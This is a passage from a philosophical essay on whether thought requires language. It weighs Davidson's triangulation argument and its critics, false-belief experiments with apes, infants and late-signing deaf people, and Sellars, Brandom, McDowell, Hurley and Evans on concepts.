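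In practice we understand each other because we tend to notice the same things. Ludwig agrees, but points out that this is a fact about our psychology, whereas Davidson wanted public facts about a creature's behaviour and surroundings to determine what it thinks. What we notice is also a poor guide to the thoughts of animals that notice different things, such as scents or changes in a magnetic field.

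### One argument instead of two

Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen think the critics have gone wrong by examining these two uses of triangulation separately. Verheggen defends a combined version in her part of their book, *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, and restates it in thirteen steps in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (2020).

The argument starts from a form of externalism, the view that what our most basic thoughts are about depends partly on what has typically caused them. These causes are ambiguous in distance, as with the bell and the vibrating air, and in aspect, meaning which features of the cause matter. Someone who responds to a blackberry bush may be responding to its fruit, its colour or its place beside a stream. The two lionesses can settle the distance, because the gazelle is the common cause of their responses. The aspect remains ambiguous, because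 any set of causes has endless properties in common.

Verheggen concludes that the thinker must determine which causes count as similar. But thinking that two causes are similar can't be enough to make them similar, or the thinker could never be wrong. The thinker must therefore be able to distinguish what seems the same from what is the same, which requires the concept of objectivity. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Verheggen (2018) takes this to support Davidson's assumption, which he held before he wrote about triangulation, that nobody can have language or thought without this concept.

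The book uses an example, which Ludwig quotes, to explain why one creature could not have the concept alone. A solitary creature regularly finds blackberries on a certain bush, and one day there are none. Perhaps this is the same bush, now empty, or perhaps she took a wrong turn. Whichever she thinks will be correct according to her, and nobody is there to tell her otherwise. Suppose instead that two people come to the empty bush, and one says it is the same bush while the other says they took a wrong turn. Neither can settle the matter just by deciding. For Verheggen, people can have the idea of different perspectives on one objective world because they can resolve such disagreements.

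If this argument works, it answers Ludwig's example of the withered tree. The walker can correct herself only if she first thinks there is a man on the hillside, and on Verheggen's view someone who had never talked with anyone could not think that.

The doubtful part is the claim that the solitary creature can't be wrong by her own standards. Ludwig objects that wrong decisions have consequences, and that acting on them will often reveal the mistake. If she remembers that the bush grew beside an oddly shaped rock, she can look for the rock. She has to rely on her own judgement about what she finds, but the two people at the bush also have only their own judgements, and they may agree and both be wrong. If they are wrong, it is because of where the bush actually is, and the solitary creature could be wrong for the same reason.

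Verheggen answers that Ludwig has misunderstood the form of the argument. It is a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to show that the claim leads to an impossible result. Verheggen assumes that the solitary creature has thoughts, asks whether it could then get the concept of objectivity by disagreeing with itself, and concludes that it could not and therefore had no thoughts. This clarifies the argument's aim, but the argument still relies on the claim that the creature could never settle such a disagreement objectively, which Ludwig denies.

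Ludwig also argues that a second person adds nothing. He imagines that an exact duplicate of an English speaker forms by chance out of sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island. This duplicate, Robin, has never talked with anyone, but she behaves just as the original would. If her behaviour fits some bizarre interpretation of her thoughts as well as it fits the natural one, then the behaviour of a second duplicate, Friday, should fit a matching bizarre interpretation. The two interpretations should still fit together when Robin and Friday meet and argue about blackberries. Verheggen replies that nobody could interpret the pair just by watching them, because an interpreter has to interact with them. Whoever is right, the example concerns whether a thinker needs company rather than language, since Robin could talk to a visitor straight away. Ludwig notes that Davidson could drop the requirement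 of actual communication and still hold that thought requires the ability to speak and to interpret others.

For creatures that can't speak, the main question is whether a thinker has to determine which causes count as similar. Burge's account of perception suggests not, since someone can see a plate as round from many angles without having determined what counts as the same shape. Davidson himself thought a creature could learn nothing unless it was born with a tendency to treat some things as alike. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, critics also point to animals that correct their perceptual errors by recalibrating the information they started with. Verheggen answers that such abilities don't supply the aspects under which we think of things. But experiments like the one with the monkey's swapped boxes can provide some evidence about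 aspects. They can't exclude every alternative, and conversation can't either, because two people may agree about every bush they have seen and still mean slightly different things by "bush".

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that the argument is circular, because it makes language and thought depend on the concept of objectivity and makes that concept depend on language and thought. Verheggen accepts the circle but says it is a rich one that also includes fixed meanings and triangulation. This reasonably describes how these abilities fit together in people who have all of them, but it is much less useful against someone who thinks a chimpanzee has only some of them.

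### Holding a thought in mind

In 2003, José Bermúdez defended a claim close to the third premise on different grounds. His argument addresses the gap in Lurz's objection by giving a reason why a creature would need language to ascribe a belief, even to a creature without language. To ascribe a belief to Malcolm's dog, an observer has to think about the dog's thought that the cat is in the oak. We can't look at a thought as we can look at a cat, so we have to hold it in mind in some other way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Bermúdez held that we can do this only by saying, writing or bringing to mind a sentence that expresses the thought. Once we have the sentence "The cat is in the oak", we can ask whether it is true, what follows from it and who believes it. On this argument, an animal that can't think about sentences can't think about thoughts either.

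Bermúdez accepts, however, that animals have thoughts about the world. If he is right, the third premise is true but the second is false, so Davidson's conclusion still doesn't follow. Bermúdez also thinks that reasoning about what is possible, about the past and future, or about all things of a certain kind involves thinking about thoughts, so he concludes that animals can reason only about observable states of affairs in their surroundings.

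Lurz also criticised this argument in 2007. The argument is most convincing when someone is examining a thought, for instance to check whether it follows from another. Ascribing a belief may require less. Suppose a chimpanzee sees a rival watch someone put food in the left box. The food is moved to the right box while the rival is away, and the chimpanzee still expects the rival to go left. The chimpanzee has to represent food in the left box, connect this with the rival, and keep it separate from its own information that the food is on the right. A mental picture of the boxes could represent food on the left as well as a sentence could. Neither the picture nor the sentence "The food is in the left box" would by itself show whose view it was. The chimpanzee needs some way to treat the picture as the rival's view and not its own, and Bermúdez's argument doesn't show that only a creature with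 words could do this.

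## Can false beliefs be understood without language?

Bermúdez thought that only a creature with language could ascribe beliefs, but psychologists have tested whether apes and infants expect others to act on false beliefs. If any creature without language has this expectation, Davidson's third premise is false even on the demanding reading.

### Sally's marble

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the usual test, a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. A child who has watched this has to say where Sally will think the marble is.

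The right answer is the basket. To give it, the child has to keep Sally's belief about where the marble is separate from their own. Her belief has to be false because, if she had stayed and watched, the child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

The question's wording is fairly complicated, and a three-year-old who answers "the box" may have understood what Sally believes but misunderstood the question. Apes and infants can't answer it. In nonverbal versions, researchers watch what the subject does, such as which box it opens for someone, or record where it looks and for how long.

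### Where apes expect a man to search

Apes failed the earlier tests, in which they could get food only by working out what someone else falsely believed. In 2016, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues reported a different result in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They tracked the eyes of 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as the apes watched short films about a man and an ape-like character called King Kong.

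In the first film, King Kong hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches, then moves to the other and finally runs away. In one version, the man sees the move but misses the escape, so he should search the second haystack. In the other, he misses both and should search the first. The film ends as the man walks toward the middle, before he chooses. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first at the one where he should think King Kong was. This split could easily be due to chance (p = .098). In the second film, which involved a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box (p = .016). Among the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the overall effect was moderate (r = .42).

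King Kong and the stone were gone by the time the man searched, so the apes weren't simply looking at what he wanted. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would have been right in only one of the two versions, but the apes did about equally well in both.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed a low-level explanation for the results of a similar study of infants. She suggested that the infants may not have noticed the object moving while the actor was looking elsewhere, and so imagined it in its old place. Krupenye and colleagues checked the eye-tracking records and found that the apes had followed all the movements closely.

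Krupenye and colleagues had more difficulty ruling out another explanation, that the apes may have relied on a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. An ape might learn this rule from watching people, without understanding that the man in the test believes anything. Krupenye and colleagues accepted that the rule could in principle explain the results of any test in which an object changes places, though they thought it fitted poorly with the varied other evidence about what apes understand of each other.

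### A barrier that only the ape had tested

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tried to rule this out. Each ape first spent several minutes with a barrier covered in white fabric. For some apes the fabric was opaque, and for others it was a mesh they could see through up close. The two barriers looked identical from a distance.

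All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man sees King Kong hide an object in a box and then goes behind the barrier. King Kong moves the object to a second box and then takes the object away. An ape that has learned that the barrier is opaque should expect the man to search the first box, but one that has learned that it is see-through should not, because the man will have seen King Kong take the object.

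Of the 47 apes tested, 30 looked at the boxes when the man reached toward them. The 13 that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box than at the second, while the other 17 showed no reliable preference. The difference between the groups was moderate (r = .39, p = .033). But the groups' first looks didn't differ significantly, with seven of the 13 looking first at the first box, compared with six of the 17. This is awkward because first looks were the main measure in 2016. Kano and colleagues replied that total looking time has also given more consistent results in human studies, perhaps because it allows more time for an expectation to form.

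Both groups saw the man do the same things, so a rule about his visible behaviour can't explain why their gaze differed. A more elaborate rule could explain it, because an ape may have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight and expect people to search the last place to which they had a clear line. Kano and colleagues accepted this possibility. The ape would still have to apply what it had learned from its own viewpoint to someone else's.

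### Helping a man with the wrong box

Looking is also a rather indirect sign of understanding. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) tested apes' actions instead. They taught 34 apes to unlock two boxes. A man put an object in one, and an assistant later moved it to the other and locked both. The man then tugged at the first box, which was now empty, and failed to open it.

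If the man was away when the object moved, he presumably thinks it is still in the first box and wants it, so the helpful response is to unlock the other box. If he watched the move, he must want the empty box open for some other reason. The apes unlocked the box containing the object in 76.5 per cent of trials when the man had been away and 53.1 per cent when he had watched (r = .42). In a second study, 29 of the same apes unlocked that box in 72.0 per cent of trials when the man had a false belief and 50.1 per cent when he had never seen the object go into either box (r = .41). So the apes weren't just assuming that anyone who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it.

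The evidence is weakest in the trials where the man had watched the move. If the apes had fully understood him, they should have preferred to unlock the empty box, but they chose at random. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes may find it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. The rule about where people search could also explain all these results if an ape can apply it in reverse. The ape would infer that a man probably wants his object if he tugs at the place where he last saw it, but could not tell what he wants if he tugs somewhere else.

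### Beliefs, or something like beliefs

An ape might do more than follow a rule and still not have the full concept of belief. As Kano and colleagues explain, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for tracking other minds. The simpler one represents a person as having "registered" an object at the last place they encountered it, even if the object has since moved. The other is slower and more flexible, and represents beliefs as such. An ape with only the simpler system could pass every test in which an object changes places.

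A registration can fail to match the world, so it is somewhat like a belief. On Roskies's intermediate reading, representing a registration may be enough for having the concept of belief, if attributing any state with content counts as having it. But a registration lacks opacity, because it relates a person to an object regardless of how the person thinks of it.

Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other. A man sees the red side as the toy goes into the left box. Later he sees the blue side as the toy moves from the left box to the right one, and he takes it for a different toy. If he wants the red toy, he should search on the left, where he believes it still is. But an ape that tracks only registrations should expect him to search on the right, where he last encountered that same toy. Kano and colleagues say that tests involving mistakes about identity are needed to find out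 whether apes represent beliefs or only something similar.

### Pointing for a partner who has not seen

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes would act on another's ignorance. An experimenter hid food under one of three cups, and a bonobo got the food if its human partner found it. A barrier stood between the partner and the cups during the hiding, but in half of the test trials the barrier had a window that let the partner see. The partner then waited ten seconds, during which the bonobo could point.

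The three bonobos, all male, each had 24 trials with a partner who had seen the hiding and 24 with a partner who had not. They pointed faster and more often when the partner had not seen it. The odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high in those trials (odds ratio 0.29 for the partner who had seen, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). Catherine Crockford, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos had shown the effect, and that she would like to see the study done with more animals.

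Critics have offered two simpler explanations. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, notes that the bonobos had many practice trials in which the partner watched the hiding and then handed over the food without any pointing. They may have learned not to point when the partner could see, whereas not pointing when he couldn't see would have earned them food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that learning during the test changed the bonobos' pointing, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the practice trials.

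Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, argue that a bonobo might have no view about what its partner knows. They compare it to a prisoner in a dungeon who bangs on the window and points a passing stranger to the key outside. The prisoner needn't think the stranger is ignorant, only that pointing might make the stranger act. A better sign of understanding ignorance would be surprise when an ignorant person guesses correctly among 50 hiding places on the first try.

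Even if Townrow and Krupenye are right, ignorance is not false belief, because a partner who has no idea which cup hides the food isn't mistaken about it. The bonobos are also not ideal examples of creatures without language. One of them, Kanzi, had learned to communicate with people using symbols on a keyboard, though this falls well short of language in Davidson's sense.

### Infants who seemed to pass

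In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005), Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used looking time to test 56 infants. An actor hid a toy in one of two boxes. In one condition, the toy then moved to the other box without the actor seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the box where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants had expected her to act on her false belief. Children don't pass the spoken version of the test until more than two years after this age.

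Other researchers soon reported similar results with different methods, and many psychologists came to think that some understanding of belief appears very early. Attempts to repeat the studies have been less encouraging. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where a mistaken actor would search. Krupenye and colleagues later adapted this test for apes. Two researchers from the 2007 study took part in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, which tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. Only about half of the children looked at the right place even when they didn't have to consider the actor's belief. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they understand beliefs, but it casts doubt on the method.

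A manuscript included in Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) describes Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy's 2018 survey of 65 published and unpublished studies. Kulke and Rakoczy found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications, whichever method the researchers used.

Kaltefleiter (2022) tested the same 185 children at two, three and four years old, and they did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in the other. Kano and colleagues suggest that children with similar results in other studies simply looked at the last place the object had been, and some of Kaltefleiter's children may have done the same. That place matches the actor's belief if the actor saw the object's last move, but not if the actor missed it. This explanation doesn't fit the apes, which did well in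 both versions of the King Kong films.

### A bear, a mouse and 521 toddlers

The disagreement led to ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between researchers who had found positive results and researchers who had not. They began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

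Toddlers and adults watched an animated bear chase a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In the practice trials, both groups looked at the exit the bear would use before it came out to find the mouse. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other, and the bear either watched the move or missed it. Anyone keeping track of what the bear knew should have looked more at the exit near the mouse when the bear had watched the move than when it had missed it.

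Adults did this, with a difference of about 20 percentage points in looking time. Toddlers did the opposite, looking at the exit near the mouse about 10 percentage points more when the bear didn't know where the mouse was. The data were about 21 times as likely on a model that included this difference as on one that didn't. Schuwerk and colleagues had not predicted the result and could only speculate about its cause. The toddlers switched their gaze between the bear and the mouse less often than the adults, so they may have lost track of what the bear had seen. They may also have grown bored with the trials in which the bear watched, because these resembled the practice trials. A more ambitious explanation is that they expected the mouse to help the ignorant bear by giving away its hiding place.

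The experiment involved no false beliefs, so its result does not show that toddlers can't understand them. But if this method can't show that toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, it can't provide good evidence of any more demanding ability.

Other methods may provide better evidence. In Woo (2022), *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, toddlers watched two characters open boxes for a third character who wanted a toy. When the two hadn't seen the toys change places, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be. They seem to have judged the character by what it was trying to do. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) warn that a child could pass some nonverbal tests by tracking only who knows and who doesn't. That explanation fits Woo's result less well, because a character who merely didn't know where the toy was would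 have had no reason to choose one box over the other.

Infants and toddlers are also imperfect test cases for Davidson's argument because they are already learning language. Fifteen-month-olds understand some words. In another study in Zimmer's dissertation, 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think", as shown by where they looked when speakers used the two verbs. If children this young understood false beliefs, that would show that they don't first need to master adult grammar, but not that they could do it without any language.

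### Growing up with little language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born, so many have little access to language in their first years. Deaf children with deaf parents who sign to them learn a first language at the usual age. If language helps children understand false beliefs, the first group should pass false-belief tests later than the second.

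In *Deafness, Conversation and Theory of Mind* (1995), Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that about two thirds of 26 signing deaf children aged 8 to 13 failed a version of the Sally story. For *Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Children with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age, but those with hearing parents were delayed, whether they signed or spoke English. The delay also appeared on tests that required very few words.

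Children's vocabulary predicted whether they would pass false-belief tests, and so did their understanding of sentences that contain another sentence, such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". Such a sentence can be true even if the sentence inside it is false, so learning to use sentences like this could give a child a way to represent a false belief. But children who understand them may also have had more conversations of every kind, which could also explain why they pass.

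Deaf adults in Nicaragua provide a test of whether late-signing children just need more time to understand false beliefs. Deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when new schools brought deaf children together and the pupils began to create one. Later pupils learned it from them and made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared these groups in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), using a picture-based test. The older signers, who were by then adults and had learned an early form of the language, used few signs for mental states and mostly failed. Younger signers did much better. About two years later, older signers had learned more signs for mental states and had improved on the test.

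These adults had spent more than twenty years among other people, so a lack of time or company can't explain why they failed at first. They improved as their language developed, which also makes it less likely that a permanent effect of their upbringing caused the failure. However, the groups were small, and people were not randomly assigned to learn a richer language.

In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding in the Absence of Linguistic Input*, Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) studied adults in Nicaragua with still less language. These were homesigners, deaf people who have never learned a conventional language and communicate with gestures they developed at home. They did about as well as the comparison groups on tests of what another person can see and on a false-photograph test, in which someone photographs an object, the object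 is moved, and the subject has to say where it is in the picture. But they did worse on false-belief tests, even ones that required little language. Since the photograph test also requires distinguishing an outdated representation from the facts, the difficulty seems to have been with beliefs in particular.

This is the best evidence for the third premise on its demanding reading. It suggests that people ordinarily need language, or the conversations that come with it, to acquire the concept of false belief. It doesn't rule out that some creature could acquire it in another way.

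The same evidence is a problem for the rest of Davidson's position. The older Nicaraguan signers talked with each other, and they surely had beliefs about their work, friends and families. If failing the test means lacking the concept of belief, they are counterexamples to his second premise, as the three-year-olds are, and they also count against his claim that conversation is enough to show that someone grasps the difference between what is believed and what is true. He could avoid this only by saying that the concept he had in mind requires less than passing the test, but then the late signers' failures would no longer support his third premise.

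### Losing language as an adult

In *Evidence for Cognition without Grammar from Causal Reasoning and "Theory of Mind" in an Agrammatic Aphasic Patient* (2000), Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described S.A., a man with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. He still understood many single words but could no longer understand or produce sentences in speech or writing. He nevertheless passed tests in which he had to work out that another person would have a false belief about what was in a container.

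Apperly and colleagues reported a similar case in *Intact First- and Second-Order False Belief Reasoning in a Patient with Severely Impaired Grammar* (2006). Their patient, P.H., had great difficulty with grammar, including sentences of the form "Sally thinks that…", but did well on nonverbal false-belief tests, even when they involved one person's mistaken belief about what another person believed.

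These cases count against Bermúdez if he means that a person must form a sentence each time they ascribe a belief, since S.A. and P.H. ascribed beliefs with very little grammar. But both men had used language normally for decades before their injuries. Their abilities show that a concept can survive the loss of grammar, but not that anyone could acquire it without language. Ludwig's reconstruction of Davidson requires only that a creature communicates, *or has communicated*, in a shared language, and both men meet that condition.

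In *Language is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue more broadly that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. People with severe aphasia can still reason about causes, numbers and other minds, and in brain scans of healthy people, the areas that process language respond very little during many kinds of thinking. Conversely, some people have good language but poor reasoning.

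This is strong evidence that adults can think without using their language system at that moment, but weaker evidence about how they acquired their concepts. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that children who grow up with little access to language suffer in many areas of cognition, since they miss an important way to learn about the world, but point out that such people are still capable of complex thought. Together, these points count against Davidson's conclusion that a creature without language has no thoughts, but they leave open whether the particular concept of a false belief depends on having had language.

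Later work has mostly extended the case about adult reasoning. In *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning Reveals that the Language of Thought is not Natural Language* (2025), Hope Kean and colleagues, including Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Varley, reported that people do not use the brain's language areas to solve logic problems, and that some people with severe aphasia can still solve them. The findings challenge the view that logical reasoning is silent speech, but these subjects had also learned a language before the study.

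### What would settle the matter

To refute the third premise on the demanding reading, a test would need subjects who have never had a language. Adults with aphasia don't qualify, and toddlers and symbol-trained apes are doubtful cases. Apes without symbol training are better candidates, as are infants too young to follow speech, if researchers can find a method that works reliably with them.

The actor would also have to hold a false belief rather than simply be ignorant, and the situation would have to be new enough that the subjects couldn't have learned what to do from earlier rewards. A mistake about identity, like the one about the red and blue toy, would distinguish beliefs from registrations. The experimenters could make the actor's mistake depend on something that only the subject has experienced, as Kano and colleagues did with their barrier, so that it is less plausible that the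 subject is following a rule about visible behaviour. They should predict a definite response both when the actor's belief is true and when it is false, since chance performance in one condition made the helping study hard to interpret. They would first need to show that the same subjects can predict an actor's behaviour when no false belief is involved.

Even then, a defender of Davidson could describe a still more complicated rule that produces the same predictions. But if apes correctly predicted several kinds of mistake, including mistakes about identity, the first time they encountered each kind, the rule would have to connect what people see, how things appear to them and what they want, and combine these in new ways. It would be hard to say what a four-year-old's concept of belief has that such a rule lacks.

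Failures would be harder to interpret, because a subject may fail a test for many reasons. The most useful evidence in Davidson's favour would come from people learning a first language late. If these learners took wordless tests repeatedly and began to predict mistaken actions only after they could talk about what people think, the case for language would be stronger, though it would still concern how human beings acquire the concept of belief.

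## Do concepts exist only in a practice of giving reasons?

One argument for lingualism does not depend on whether apes understand false beliefs, because it is about concepts in general, not just the concept of belief. A creature needs the concept of red to believe that a cup is red. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and several of his followers argued that concepts belong to a practice of giving and asking for reasons, which people enter by learning a language. If they are right, an ape cannot have beliefs about cups or minds.

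### Noticing that something is red

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Tyler Burge called Sellars's 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" the most influential paper of its period. John Locke, George Berkeley and David Hume had disagreed about how people can think of something general, such as triangles as opposed to one particular triangle, but all three assumed that anyone who has a sensation of a particular shade of red is thereby aware of it as that shade. In the essay, Sellars denied this. A newborn looking at a red ball has a sensation of red, but noticing that the ball is red, and so like other red things, is a further step. He concluded that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair".

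Suppose people become aware of redness by learning to associate the word "red" with a group of similar things. If a child must notice that the things are alike to form this association, the child is aware of a resemblance before having the word, so the association doesn't explain that awareness. Sellars therefore supposed that the association forms without any such noticing. He called this view psychological nominalism. He denied that anyone is aware of a system of kinds and facts before learning a language, but he did not mean that concepts are just words.

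In Sellars's argument, the child either notices a resemblance or merely responds to things that resemble each other. Burge's account of perception suggests a third possibility, that the visual system might represent two balls as the same colour before the child has learned any words. Sellars needed a reason not to count this as awareness of a kind of thing.

Sellars comes closest to giving one in his discussion of reports. A person might say "This is green" in front of green things as dependably as a thermometer registers heat, and others could then infer from the words that something green was there. Sellars held that the words express knowledge only if the speaker could draw that inference too. To do so, the speaker must know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. On his view, then, nobody can know by looking that one thing is green without knowing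 a good deal else. He wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons".

Sellars's account of knowledge is demanding. A four-year-old seems able to see that a crayon is green without any view about standard conditions. Even if Sellars is right about knowledge, a child might have the concept of green, and use it in a belief, without meeting every condition for knowledge, so the argument still needs an account of what a concept is.

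### What the parrot is missing

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot sorts things correctly, but so does a thermostat, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". For Brandom, grasping a concept means knowing in practice what follows from applying it and what applying it follows from. This view, inferentialism, implies that nobody can have only one concept, because there would be no other concepts to connect it to by inference.

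Suppose someone says that a berry is red. It follows that the berry is coloured and, if berries of this kind redden as they ripen, that it is ripe. The berry cannot also be green all over. The speaker could justify the remark by saying that the berry is scarlet, or that they saw it in good light.

An animal could show some of these links without words. A monkey that picks red berries and leaves green ones acts as if red berries were ripe. If it has learned that food is in a plain red box, and gives up on a box after glimpsing a green corner, it acts as if a green box could not be red. An experimenter could teach it to slide the lids of crimson and brick-red boxes, then see whether it slides the lid of a scarlet one. The link from red to coloured is harder to show, because animals have little reason to treat coloured things alike. But the monkey might learn to choose green and blue cards over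 grey ones, and then choose a red card the first time it sees one.

Justification is the hardest part of this practice to attribute to an animal. A monkey that carried a berry out of the shade for a better look would be doing something like checking its evidence, but it could not tell anyone that it had seen the berry in good light, or answer a doubter.

Brandom's parrot is an awkward example for a lingualist, because it has the word "red" but lacks any connection between that word and other things it could say or do. The comparison is good evidence that such connections matter, but it doesn't show that they have to be between sentences. Someone who thinks a monkey has the concept of red can therefore agree with Brandom about the parrot.

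Following Sellars, Brandom also holds that many inferences don't depend on logic. Someone who infers from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh relies on the concepts of west and east, not on an unstated premise beginning with "if". This seems to help the case for animal inference, since a creature would not need the concepts "if" or "not" to make an inference. But Brandom quotes Sellars considering the view that such trains of thought are only "activated associations which mimic inference". Sellars rejected this view of human thought, but a sceptic can still hold it about the monkey.

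Brandom (2018) requires speech because he thinks that to make a claim is to take on a commitment, and that one can always ask whether the speaker is entitled to it. To understand the claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it and what is incompatible with it. These are questions about what the speaker ought to infer, not what the speaker tends to infer. A monkey that took red berries to be unripe would have an odd tendency, but on this view it would not be breaking any rule of reasoning.

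The monkey would still be wrong about the berries. Brandom could reply that this makes its expectation false but doesn't make its inference bad, since a bad inference can have a true conclusion by luck. The two faults are different, but the inference itself can be judged by whether berries like these are usually unripe when they are red. People may need to talk to discover this pattern, or to criticise one another for ignoring it, but the pattern doesn't depend on their talking.

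### Reasons or mere causes

John McDowell came to a similar view by thinking about perception. In *Mind and World* (1994), he asked how seeing a red cup can give someone a reason to believe that the cup is red. If the experience were only an effect of light on the eye, it could cause the belief but not justify it. McDowell concluded that experience must already involve concepts. A person sees that the cup is red, which is also something they can believe, doubt or offer as a reason. They acquire the concepts by learning a language and its ways of reasoning as they grow up.

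McDowell accepted that animals, unlike thermostats, perceive their surroundings, respond intelligently to them and feel pain and fear. But he held that an animal's surroundings present it only with problems and opportunities, whereas a person experiences a world that exists independently of anyone's needs.

This makes sense of much animal behaviour, but it assumes that a perception must involve concepts to be a reason for anything. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that this may be true of reasons for belief but not of reasons for action. In her view, an animal can act for its own reasons if it can make mistakes and can combine its aims and information flexibly, trying different means to one end or using one means for different ends. Neither condition requires the animal to be able to use everything it knows for any purpose.

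Hurley gives the example of a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C. It infers that A dominates C and uses this in pursuing various goals. But it might know that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B more than C, and still be unable to infer that A has more than C. Hurley calls reasoning abilities that are limited to certain subjects in this way "islands of practical rationality", and she claims only that they are possible.

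Descartes would have denied that the monkey reasons even about rank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he took reason to be a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, and counted an animal's skill at one task as evidence against reason if the animal was hopeless at others. But people also reason better in some situations than in others. Hurley mentions research suggesting that they are much better at noticing a broken rule when breaking it is cheating than when a rule of the same logical form concerns something else. She does not conclude that people lack concepts, because their speech shows that they have general abilities even when they fail to use them.

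The possibility of mistakes is harder to explain. A thermostat can do different things to reach the same temperature, but nothing about how it works determines whether it has missed one target or hit another. Hurley suggests that animals differ because they are more complex and because evolution shaped their abilities to do particular things. She admits she has no decisive argument for this, but points out that the same puzzle arises for people who can talk. Someone who draws the inference about rank but not the one about fruit may be misapplying a general rule, or correctly following a rule that covers only rank. It isn't clear how being able to speak would settle which rule the person is following.

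Hurley reserves "concept" for abilities that carry over to any context, and she allows that such abilities may depend on language. She thinks that whether the monkey has rudimentary concepts or none is a matter of terminology. So a follower of Sellars could accept most of her reply, as long as having a belief requires more than having a reason for action.

Sterelny's *Charting control-space*, a reply to her earlier paper *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), agrees that a great deal lies between habit machines and full agents, but doubts that everyday psychological terms are the right ones for describing it. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that if animals invent new means to their ends by reasoning, they are probably self-conscious too, which would make the islands harder to separate from the rest of the mind.

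### Can a dog think that a cat is chasing it?

The British philosopher Gareth Evans stated the demand for generality more exactly in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), as the generality constraint. If a thinker can think that *a* is F, it must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G it has an idea of, and that *b* is F, for any *b* it can think about. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, and described the constraint as an ideal that human thought meets only approximately.

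Suppose a dog can think that it is chasing a cat. If this thought has separate parts for the dog, the cat and chasing, the dog should also be able to think that the cat is chasing it. Running away from an angry cat is weak evidence that it can, because the dog may have one state that makes it run after cats and another that makes it run away from them, with nothing in common between the two. It would be better evidence if what the dog learned in one role helped it in the other. For instance, if several cats escaped from the dog through a gap in the hedge, and the dog then used that gap the first time something chased it, it would seem to have connected the two situations.

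Language is not part of the constraint. The constraint supports lingualism only if animals cannot meet it, or if a creature must meet it in full to count as having any concepts. Two chapters of *The Philosophy of Animal Minds* (Lurz, ed., 2009) reject these conditions by considering very simple creatures.

Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey conclude from the honeybee's waggle dance that bees have an inner language of thought like the one Fodor proposed, and that they really have the states researchers ascribe to them. A dancing bee shows other bees the direction of a food source by the angle of its run, and the distance by how long the run lasts. A bee that can signal one distance in one direction can signal it in many others. This is only a limited generality, though, and it would not satisfy Evans unless bees could also combine directions and distances with whatever else they can think about.

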